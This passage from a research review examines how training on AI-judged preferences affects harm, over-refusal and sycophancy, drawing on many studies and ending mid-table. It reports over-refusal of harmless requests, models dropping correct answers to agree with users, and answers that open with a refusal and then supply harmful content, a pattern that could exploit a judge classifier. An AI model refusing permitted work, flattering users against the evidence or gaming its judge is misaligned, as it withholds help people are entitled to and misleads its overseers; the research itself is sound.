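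The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why such a severe limit could help. A preference model fits a label of p best when the gap between the two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the penalized objective behind DPO, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(gap/β). The table uses a β of 0.1 for illustration.

| Label for the preferred answer | Best-fitting score gap | Odds multiplied by |
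|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| 80% | 1.39 | about 1 million |
| 99% | 4.60 | about 10^20 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Real training stops well short of these figures, and a real preference model has to average over conflicting labels, but the effect is in the same direction. A 60% label still indicates which answer is better, and it pushes the policy toward extremes much less. This probably also kept the AI's harmlessness labels from overwhelming the human helpfulness labels.

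*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to keep a judge's uncertainty in the reward. The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. In one version, the reward for answering a harmful prompt was one minus Jev's probability. In the other, the reward was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

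The team then looked for harm that Jev had missed by counting answers to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, labeled unsafe. In the main run with the probability reward, these answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the total. With the all-or-nothing reward, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Attack success on the HarmBench test still fell in both runs, from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so a developer who looked only at HarmBench would have seen an improvement.

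Rounding probably causes two problems here. An answer with a 45% probability of harm gets the full reward, so the reward doesn't favor safer answers over it. Ties also become common, and a group of eight equal rewards provides no training signal. Under the all-or-nothing reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts were ties, and the few others gave unusually large signals. Under the probability reward, 70–75% were ties.

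The evidence that missed harm rose is stronger than the estimate of how much it rose. Two people checked answers from the probability runs that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of them. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. The true rise under the all-or-nothing reward may therefore be much smaller than the classifier's estimate.

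Lee, Moon and colleagues also trained Llama against WildGuard, an open safety classifier. In one of two runs, answers that WildGuard confidently rated safe but another judge, gpt-oss-120b, labeled harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts. Most of the answers behind this increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. A judge that labels an answer safe because it opens with a refusal would reward this behavior, though the team didn't test whether WildGuard does this.

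### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed the judge and its instructions at the same time. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They trained one preference model on the original human labels from Anthropic's public set of harmlessness comparisons, and another on labels for the same set from PaLM 2 L, a large model that judged every pair in both orders to cancel its position bias. They then used each preference model to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, and human raters marked the resulting answers as harmless or harmful.

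| Training | Harmless answers | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 64% | 64% |
| Human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

The AI-feedback model did better even though its preference model agreed with held-out human labels on slightly fewer pairs (69.7% against 72.1%). One explanation is that the AI's labels were more consistent than the crowdworkers' and so gave a clearer signal. Another is that the AI judge favored refusals more strongly, and the policy learned to refuse more.

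The harmless rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't count over-refusal. The same problem affects harm ratings of released models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), refusals fell into the lowest category of the harm scale, and the Claude models' high refusal rates contributed to their low harm scores.

The Google experiment's design makes this omission more serious. The team trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the harmless model had no reward for being useful. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged excessive refusal. The researchers also chose the final version of each model from four high-scoring candidates by using another model's judgments and reading about a dozen examples. This would help them avoid an over-optimized version, but it means the published rates describe only the selected version,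 not how behavior changed during training.

The experiment also didn't test a model judging its own refusals, because the judge, PaLM 2 L, was far larger than the policy it trained. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) relays the objection that many gains from AI feedback may come from using a much stronger judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried a judge of the same size as the policy, but only on summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large judge supplied the labels. Lee and colleagues also had the starting version of a model directly score the answers of the version being trained, but only for helpfulness. People preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

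These results weaken the objection for ordinary tasks but don't settle it for refusals. On summaries, the small judge agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs and the large one on 78.0%. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the small judge chose the summary in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the large one. If judging harm is similarly hard for a small model, its labels on refusals would be considerably noisier than those behind the 88% figure.

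### The method on a small model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of the largest model Anthropic used for the method. Zhang first taught Llama to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its own answers to harmful prompts, which produced 10,000 training conversations. In the second stage, Llama wrote pairs of answers, but GPT-4o, rather than Llama, chose the less harmful one. Zhang then used DPO to train Llama on about 5,000 of these choices.

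Attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. Helpfulness, measured by a two-turn conversation test called MT-Bench, fell by 9.8%. Zhang suggests that the model lost points by declining toxic questions, but this explanation doesn't fit well because MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation. Most of the loss also came in the second turn, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a drop from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first. If the model had begun refusing more, that should have lowered the first-turn score more.

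The experiment has no over-refusal rate, but in one of its training examples, both stages moved the model away from answering an arguably harmless question. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective and got away with it. The original Llama answer is a list that begins with John Dillinger. The model's critique identifies nothing offensive in the answer but criticizes the question's admiring tone. Its revision replaces the list with a discussion of the seriousness of crime. In the second stage, GPT-4o compares two new answers and picks the one that begins with an apology and says the question would take too much research.

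The trained model also ended some answers by repeating polite closing lines, thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term that usually means a model deteriorating because it trains repeatedly on its own output. But Zhang attributes the fault to the first-stage revisions, many of which ended in strings of repeated emojis and taught the model to repeat things at the end of an answer. That needs only one round of training on messy data. Zhang proposed cleaning the revisions but didn't retrain on a cleaned set, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

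Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, which large models have and small ones lack. The evidence for this is thin. Zhang trained a model of only one size, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter run also used many times more data, mixed in helpful answers and relied on a different reinforcement learning method. Zhang's small model also improved on the measure the training targeted.

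Other results suggest that size matters but don't show a threshold. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harm, and the Google team found the same for judging summaries. But in Chacón Menke and Tan's self-critique test, models of roughly the same size differed widely. The best reviser, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason at length, removed all harmful content in several categories. At that scale, a model's family and training seem to matter at least as much as a difference of a billion parameters.

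Careful preparation of the data can also prevent the damage Zhang saw, at least in a somewhat larger model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. Before fine-tuning, they removed examples that conflicted with the constitution. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Scores on science questions and instruction following ended close to where they had started. The original model gave harmful answers to about 8% of harmful requests rewritten as math problems, and the trained models gave fewer. None of the models gave harmful answers to the plain versions, so testing only those would have shown no change. Because the judge was an outside model, the study tested training on a constitution but not self-judging.

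### Counting both kinds of error

A few experiments measure over-refusal alongside harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) compared training on human safety labels with training on rewards from a language model that graded answers against detailed rules. Both made the policy much safer. Training on the human labels raised over-refusals by almost 14% in the human evaluation, while the rule-based rewards barely changed them, probably because the AI judge's rules could specify which requests should be refused.

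Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *SAVeR²* that a single safety score is too coarse and invites exploitation by the model being trained. They trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, on four separate scores from an AI grader. One score rewards constructive advice, so a bare refusal can't earn full marks. Another model wrote grading guidelines for each prompt. They report better safety and much less over-refusal than with earlier methods, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They also mixed in harmless prompts and adjusted the training updates to protect reasoning ability, so the grader may account for only part of the improvement.

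The Jev experiment gives the most detailed figures. Lee, Moon and colleagues rewarded the policy for answering harmful prompts safely and for not refusing harmless ones, which made up 60% of the training prompts. In another version, they added a reward for helpfulness on the harmless prompts. They tested over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and on OR-Bench-Hard's 1,319 harmless prompts, which are hard to tell from harmful ones. Each pair of figures comes from two runs that differed only in random seed.

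| Model and reward | Attack success (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama, safety and refusal rewards | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama, helpfulness reward added | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| Qwen, safety and refusal rewards | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
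| Qwen, helpfulness reward added | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

After training on the safety and refusal rewards, Llama refused fewer of the difficult harmless prompts, while Qwen refused about three to four times as many as before. An audit of Jev's verdicts could not have predicted this, since the two models trained on nearly identical versions of the judge. The difference more likely came from what each model tended to write before training.

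With the helpfulness reward, Llama answered ordinary instructions better than the original model did, according to another AI judge. But the reward didn't reliably reduce over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look suspicious. Over-refusal was higher in both Llama runs with the reward than in the matching runs without it.

Differences between seeds can make drift hard to measure. With the helpfulness reward, one Qwen run ended at 70.2% over-refusal and the other at 26.6%. Checkpoints from a single run often differed by more than the reward designs did, and the researchers recommend testing several checkpoints. Anyone who compares a single run before and after training, as Zhang did, could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the method.

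Qwen's results also show that the two errors can be closely linked. The team trained eight Qwen models, including those from two further designs in which GPT-4o-mini gave some or all of the verdicts on harmful prompts. The four with attack success of 6% or less refused between 48% and 77% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while the four with higher attack success refused between 15% and 27%. Much of Qwen's apparent gain in safety may therefore have been a general shift toward refusing. This trade-off did not appear in Llama's second run with the helpfulness reward, which cut attack success from 28.7% to 3.3% and still refused fewer of the difficult harmless prompts than the original model did.

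## Sycophancy before and after training on AI preferences

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or give in to a user despite the evidence or its own earlier answer. Users often argue with refusals, so a model that learns in training to give in whenever a user objects might refuse a harmful request at first and then answer it when the user complains. A test that sends each prompt only once would miss this.

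Researchers have long suspected that human preference labels cause sycophancy. Labels from an AI judge might have the same effect, but it is unclear whether the effect extends to refusals.

### Preference models that rewarded agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

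To look for a cause of sycophancy, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

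The team examined the preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments, as in Constitutional AI. When a user stated a misconception, a persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Picking the best of up to 32 answers by score reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased while Claude 2 was trained on these scores with reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

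The AI judgments covered only harmlessness, so the preference for agreement probably came mostly from the human half of the data. These results show that a preference model can reward agreement over truth, but they provide little evidence about AI labels.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a fixed score makes a behavior more common. They start from the exact solution behind DPO, which gives each answer a weight of e^(reward/β). A small β means strong training pressure. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of this coefficient.) For any behavior that an answer either has or lacks, the solution gives:

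change in rate = old rate × (1 − old rate) × (average weight with the behavior − average weight without it) ÷ average weight of all answers

Sycophancy becomes more common exactly when sycophantic answers have a larger average weight than other answers. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether this happens. Training has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim.

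Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 20% of its answers (the numbers here are invented). Half of the agreeing answers are warm and well written and score 2, and the other half are clumsy and score 0. The remaining 80% of answers correct the user and score 1.2, which is higher than the agreeing answers' average of 1.0.

| β | Average weight, agreeing | Average weight, correcting | Agreement after training |
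|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 19.7% |
| 1 | 4.19 | 3.32 | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 38.7% |
| 0.1 | 243 million | 163,000 | 99.7% |

Weak training slightly reduces agreement because the average scores favor the corrections, but strong training increases it because the highest-scoring answers are agreements. The training in the last row is more extreme than real training.

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the labelers. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels and training is weak, agreement rises when the log-odds of labelers preferring the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they win 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative.

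The team also tested public preference models on prompts in which the user made a mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

The derivation does not require a human labeler. A model's verdicts enter the formula as win rates in the same way, but a bias toward agreement would have different origins. Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters may like answers that sound supportive or may share the user's misconception, and they see AI feedback as a possible way to avoid inheriting such biases. But an AI judge can also share a misconception, and in self-judged training it has the same misconceptions as the policy. The theorem also assumes a fixed score, so if the judge changes every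 round, the theorem applies to only one round at a time.

The formula also applies to refusals. Training makes refusals more common if they carry a larger average weight than the other answers to a prompt, and the same is true of replies that withdraw an earlier refusal. The outcome depends on which replies the judge favors, and that can only be determined by measurement.

### Thirteen checkpoints from base model to release

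Researchers can find out when sycophancy appears by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A base model has mainly learned to predict text. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then moves to training on preferences, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two lineages, OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, have public checkpoints from each main stage.

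The team showed each multiple-choice question once alone and once with a claim in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B." From the model's probabilities for the answer letters, they computed three measures:

- **Gap:** the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. A large gap means the model holds its answer firmly.
- **Push:** the amount by which the claim shrinks the gap.
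- **Flip:** the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

For example, suppose a model gives C a probability of 80% and B 10%, a gap of 2.1. After the user suggests B, the probabilities become 35% and 50%, so the push is 2.4 and the answer flips. A firmer model that starts at 97% and 1% has a gap of 4.6, so the same push doesn't change its answer. A low flip rate can therefore mean either that users have little influence on a model or that the model started with large gaps. To separate these explanations, Yao and colleagues sorted questions by gap and compared models at equal firmness.

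Every base model tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's claim pushed base models more than a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, repeated over lineages and question sets, the difference went in the same direction for base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect is priming, since mentioning an option without endorsing it moved the models at least half as much as the professor's claim did. Post-training made the top answer's lead about 2 to 20 times larger, so released models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the claims pushed them no less.

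The result was different in conversations where the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models with usable replies mostly kept their correct answers and almost never dropped their firmest ones. Where the team could compare answers of equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint dropped more of them than its base model did. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest.

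Naming an alternative answer had a larger effect. Replying "I think the answer is X" overturned 61–100% of the post-trained models' correct answers, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

| Measure | OLMo-2 7B | Tülu-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at base, SFT, DPO and release | 56%, 56%, 58%, 57% | 64%, 63%, 63%, 64% |
| Firmness | Rises at every stage | Rises through SFT and DPO, then levels off |
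| Correct answers dropped after a bare objection | Rises from SFT to DPO to release | Highest after SFT, lower after DPO |
| Firmest correct answers dropped for a named alternative | 100% at every post-trained stage | A third to three quarters, depending on the stage |

Tülu-3 was therefore most prone to giving way before any preference training. OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so its initial tendency to give way in conversation is unknown. The experiment also covered only single-letter answers, and models that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

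### Who labeled the preferences

These results are evidence about AI feedback only if a model supplied the preference labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT model judged all of the answers in Tülu-3's DPO data, and that the answers came from a pool of models. Tülu-3's fall in sycophancy after DPO therefore followed training on AI labels, though these came from an outside judge and not from the policy itself. These studies don't establish who labeled OLMo-2's pairs, so its rise in sycophancy after DPO isn't clear evidence about AI feedback.

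Blank and colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo 3, the next generation of OLMo. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every tested model answered correctly, then replied to each answer with one of 11 objections. The model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

Nearly all of the DPO data came from two sets of 125,000 pairs. In one set, GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers from the answers of 23 models. In the other, no judge was used, and the winner always came from Qwen3-32B and the loser from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the GPT-judged set alone produced less than half the increase, while training on the Qwen set alone brought the rate to 35%. Swapping the winners and losers in the Qwen set cut the rate to 0.6%.

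The DPO data contained almost no examples of a model giving in to a user, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Applied directly, the theorem would predict less agreement after training on such data. But it treats each prompt separately, while a real model generalizes from one prompt to another.

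Blank and colleagues think the policy learned a general difference between the models that wrote the winning and losing answers. They trained 15 versions, using different pairs of models to write the answers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates predicted much of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76). In the original data, Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

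This suggests that AI labels could increase sycophancy even if the judge has no preference for agreement. In these tests, stronger models were often more sycophantic, so a judge that picks the better answer may often pick the one from the more sycophantic model. The self-rewarding method should largely avoid this problem because all of its candidate answers come from one policy, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. This claim about the self-rewarding method is an inference, because the 15 training runs used pairs of different models.

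### Disagreement over the stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three model families and found that the SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

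| Test | OLMo 3 7B: SFT, DPO, release | Tülu-3 8B: SFT, DPO, release |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short objection (Blank and colleagues) | 12%, 32%, little further change | Slight fall from SFT to DPO |
| Drops a correct answer under written rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5%, 63.8%, 67.9% | 50.9%, 45.1%, 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6%, 81.8%, 93.5% | 84.8%, 92.0%, 93.5% |
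| Validates the user when giving personal advice, and similar behavior (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9%, 87.9%, 86.8% | 74.5%, 73.7%, 74.0% |

The first two tests measure similar behavior, but only the first shows a large jump at DPO in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues used objections of one or two short sentences, with no real argument. Yang and colleagues tested math and medical questions, using rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. The SFT model may already have given in often to these stronger rebuttals, leaving less room for an increase at DPO.

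Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced the behavior further back, through 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or sent a neutral message, and they measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the opposite opinion than after the neutral message. In most lineages, this gap was present before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, when instruction-style data entered the mix. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 points to 27. Between base model and release, the gap typically moved 11 points, up or down.

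This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. But Huang and Cai assigned their models verdicts to defend against a user who named the opposite verdict. Naming an alternative also made a difference in Yao and colleagues' test, where Llama-3.1's base model gave up about half of its answers. Some base models have also been trained on instruction-style data, so "base" doesn't mean quite the same thing in every model family.

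Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the released Tülu-3 8B. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's behavior without pressure, while using a model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. The average rate of giving way can therefore stay steady even when there is a change in which answers a user can overturn.

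These studies don't support a simple claim that AI preference labels make models sycophantic. In Tülu-3, the clearest case, DPO on AI labels made the model drop its answers less often but increased its agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points. Preference training could also affect sycophancy indirectly through SFT because, as Yang and colleagues point out, frontier models that have had preference training themselves wrote much of the SFT data.

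### Refusals when the user pushes back

Few experiments test whether a model withdraws a refusal when a user objects. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent a fixed series of four increasingly insistent messages to 60 models in three scenes and to 58 models in six more. Four of the nine scenes asked for something the model should refuse, such as a doctor's note for a sick day the user hadn't taken or fake customer reviews. Newer models gave way less often across the scenes. But 94% of the failures on the note and 79% on the reviews came in the first reply, before the user had objected, so those scenes mostly measured whether models refused at all.

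In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request will then answer a smaller one. The requests were for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it less often after refusing, 1.7% of the time compared with 24.7% when asked directly. No model became significantly more compliant on refusals from public benchmarks. Asking for less is a concession, though, which differs from objecting to the refusal.

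Jordan also cites an earlier observational study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations whose first response was a refusal, which suggests that an early refusal tends to persist. But in another earlier study Jordan cites, sustained persuasion after a refusal could override a model's safeguards.

Arguing a position may also prevent a refusal. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick declined to give an opinion in 29.8% of conversations when users asked for one directly. When users argued a position instead, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model. These were separate conversations about contested topics, so no model withdrew a refusal it had already given.

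*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) is the most direct test of the link between sycophancy and refusals. In three Qwen3.5 models, an intervention that reduced measured sycophancy did not consistently increase refusals of plain harmful requests, and controls that used random directions inside the model sometimes did as well or better. When the same requests came with added text urging the model to comply, fine-tuning toward sycophancy weakened refusals, and the intervention recovered part of the loss in some versions.

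None of these experiments tested how models respond to an objection to their refusal at successive checkpoints before and after training on AI labels. The claim that such training would make models withdraw refusals is therefore an inference from their behavior on factual questions and opinions. A direct test might not need long conversations. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) pushed eight models toward particular answers over several turns. Of the 2,453 answers that had changed by the end, 84.0% first changed right after the first push. If refusals behave similarly, one objection would reveal most withdrawals.

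The test would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process and then helps once the user objects, it has corrected a mistake, but a simple count of withdrawn refusals would include this as a failure.

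## Training loops with no outside judge

In most experiments so far, the AI judge was either frozen or separate from the policy. Simple arithmetic shows how much a slight bias could change the behavior of a model that supplies its own reward, and a handful of experiments show what happened to real models.

### How a constant bias compounds

Suppose a judge gives all refusals of a prompt one score and all compliant answers another, and let Δ be the refusals' score minus the compliant answers' score. Under the exact solution behind DPO, one full round of training changes the odds of refusing (refusals per compliant answer) by a fixed factor:

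new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

If the next round penalizes distance from the newest model, the factor applies again. The table shows the effect of two biases over four rounds, one that slightly favors refusing harmless requests (Δ/β = 0.5) and one that slightly favors answering harmful ones (Δ/β = −0.5). It is only an illustration, because the starting rates are invented and the biases stay constant.

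| After round | Over-refusal, Δ/β = 0.5 | Refusal of harmful requests, Δ/β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 72.0% |

Over-refusal rises by 5.5 points in the first round and 11.9 in the fourth, although the judge's bias stays constant. An accelerating curve therefore isn't evidence that the judge is getting worse. Plotting the log-odds of over-refusal is a better check, because they rise in a straight line if the bias is constant and curve upward if it is growing.

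The compounding also depends on the reference model. If every round uses the original model as its reference and the scores don't change, the solution doesn't change, and over-refusal stays at 15.5% however many rounds follow. With that fixed reference, a self-judging model could drift further only if its scores changed.

In practice, self-rewarding can change how often a model refuses a prompt only when the four responses sampled for that prompt include both refusals and compliant answers. At a refusal rate of 45%, that happens on 87% of attempts, but at 1% or 99% it happens on only 4%. Drift should therefore slow as a model gets close to always or never refusing a request, but nothing in the loop would reverse it.

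### What self-rewarding converges to

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that seems to contradict this picture. They showed that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially as the rounds go on. If that applied to refusals, a bias in the starting model would fade too.

The reward in their analysis is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, not a written verdict. Each round uses the latest model as its reference. With this reward, the exact solution raises the probability of every answer to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

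Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses a request in 10% of its samples, always in the same words, and complies in 90 different ways, each with a probability of 1%. Squaring gives 0.01 for the refusal and 0.0001 for each compliant answer, or 0.009 for all 90 together, so the refusal rate rises to 53% after one round and 99% after two. Refusals take over because the refusal was the most likely single answer, even though the model complied 90% of the time at the start. If the refusals had varied and the compliant answers had all been identical, the same arithmetic would have pushed the refusal rate toward zero.

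The theorem concerns how confident the model becomes in its favorite answer. Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its favorite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a κ₀ of 2, and one that gives it 1% has a κ₀ of 100. After T rounds with n training examples each, the share of prompts on which the favorite answer still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

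(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability of a favorite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favorite and its runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks by the same factor every round. For instance, with 10,000 examples and a c of 0.01, each additional round divides that term by about 3.3.

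This fading has a limited effect. Since c is a minimum that includes the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the fading term never exceeds the permanent one, even in the first round. A starting model that spreads its probability thinly also makes c small, which raises the permanent term.

More importantly for refusals, under the theorem a prompt is a success when the model is nearly certain of its favorite answer, whatever that answer is. A model that always refuses to explain how to kill a Python process meets this standard as well as one that always explains it. The exact update raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so the starting model's favorite remains the favorite in every round and the model becomes more certain of it.

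Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself without fitting it to any outside preference. They also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which goes beyond what they proved. The guarantee covers idealized and simple linear models, and they leave extending it to real language models as an open problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise describes self-generated rewards as sharpening a model's initial distribution, with early success followed by collapse.

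### Shrinking gaps and unstable rankings

In practice, the self-rewarding method relies on the model's written grades, and its training signal weakens over time. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike, and the team proved that the DPO update goes to zero as those representations converge.

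Similar answers provide little to learn from, which should slow drift. But when the answers are closer in quality, the judge's biases also decide more of the verdicts. Suppose the better answer leads by 1.8 points in true quality and the judge's bias gives the other answer 0.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge picks the better answer 79% of the time. If the lead falls to 0.2 points, the judge picks it only 43% of the time. DPO trains on the resulting label without accounting for how narrow the margin was.

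The team's remedy preserves the learning signal by keeping the chosen and rejected answers different. The rejected answer can come from the initial model, and the chosen one from a temporary model trained one step ahead. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on a test of general instructions, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute. However, the method could also preserve the drift in refusals if the judge dislikes them, because the initial model would keep supplying refusals to reject long after the current policy had stopped writing them.

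Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, addressed unreliable labels instead. Their method uses the previous version of the model as a second opinion:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank the five, using the reward that DPO derives from a model's own probabilities.
3. The researchers compute how well the two rankings agree, on a scale from 0 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average this over all prompts.
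4. The model trains on the best and worst answers with that average as the weight, and on the same pairs with the labels swapped with the remaining weight.

An agreement of 0.73 therefore works much like a label that is 73% certain, and it limits how far training pushes the two answers apart.

Without this correction, successive versions of Llama-3 ranked the same answers very differently. Agreement between the first two versions was 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from unrelated rankings, and they chose the same best and worst answers on only 3% of prompts. With the correction, agreement was 0.73 between the first two versions and 0.92 a round later. Llama-2, a weaker model, initially averaged 49.35% on five reasoning and question-answering tests. Its average fell to 40.08% over two rounds of plain self-rewarding but rose to 50.51% with the correction. Llama-3's average changed little under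 plain self-rewarding and rose about three points with the correction.

The tests didn't include refusals. For safety, the method's main weakness is that checking consistency only reveals errors that change from one version of the model to the next. If both versions always rank an apology first, they agree perfectly and the training applies that bias at full strength. On Llama-2, using an outside reward model for the comparison instead of the previous version improved four of the five scores after one round, which suggests that the previous version is a limited check.

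### Models that score their own safety

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the question directly in *SDGO*. Over three rounds, a model scored its own refusals and answers for safety, with no outside judge in the training. The idea came from a mismatch between judging and answering. Qwen2.5-72B recognized every request in a disguised set as harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 21% when it had to respond.

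In each round, the model wrote eight replies to every prompt. The version from the start of the round then judged the request and each reply, and those two judgments determined the reply's reward.

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
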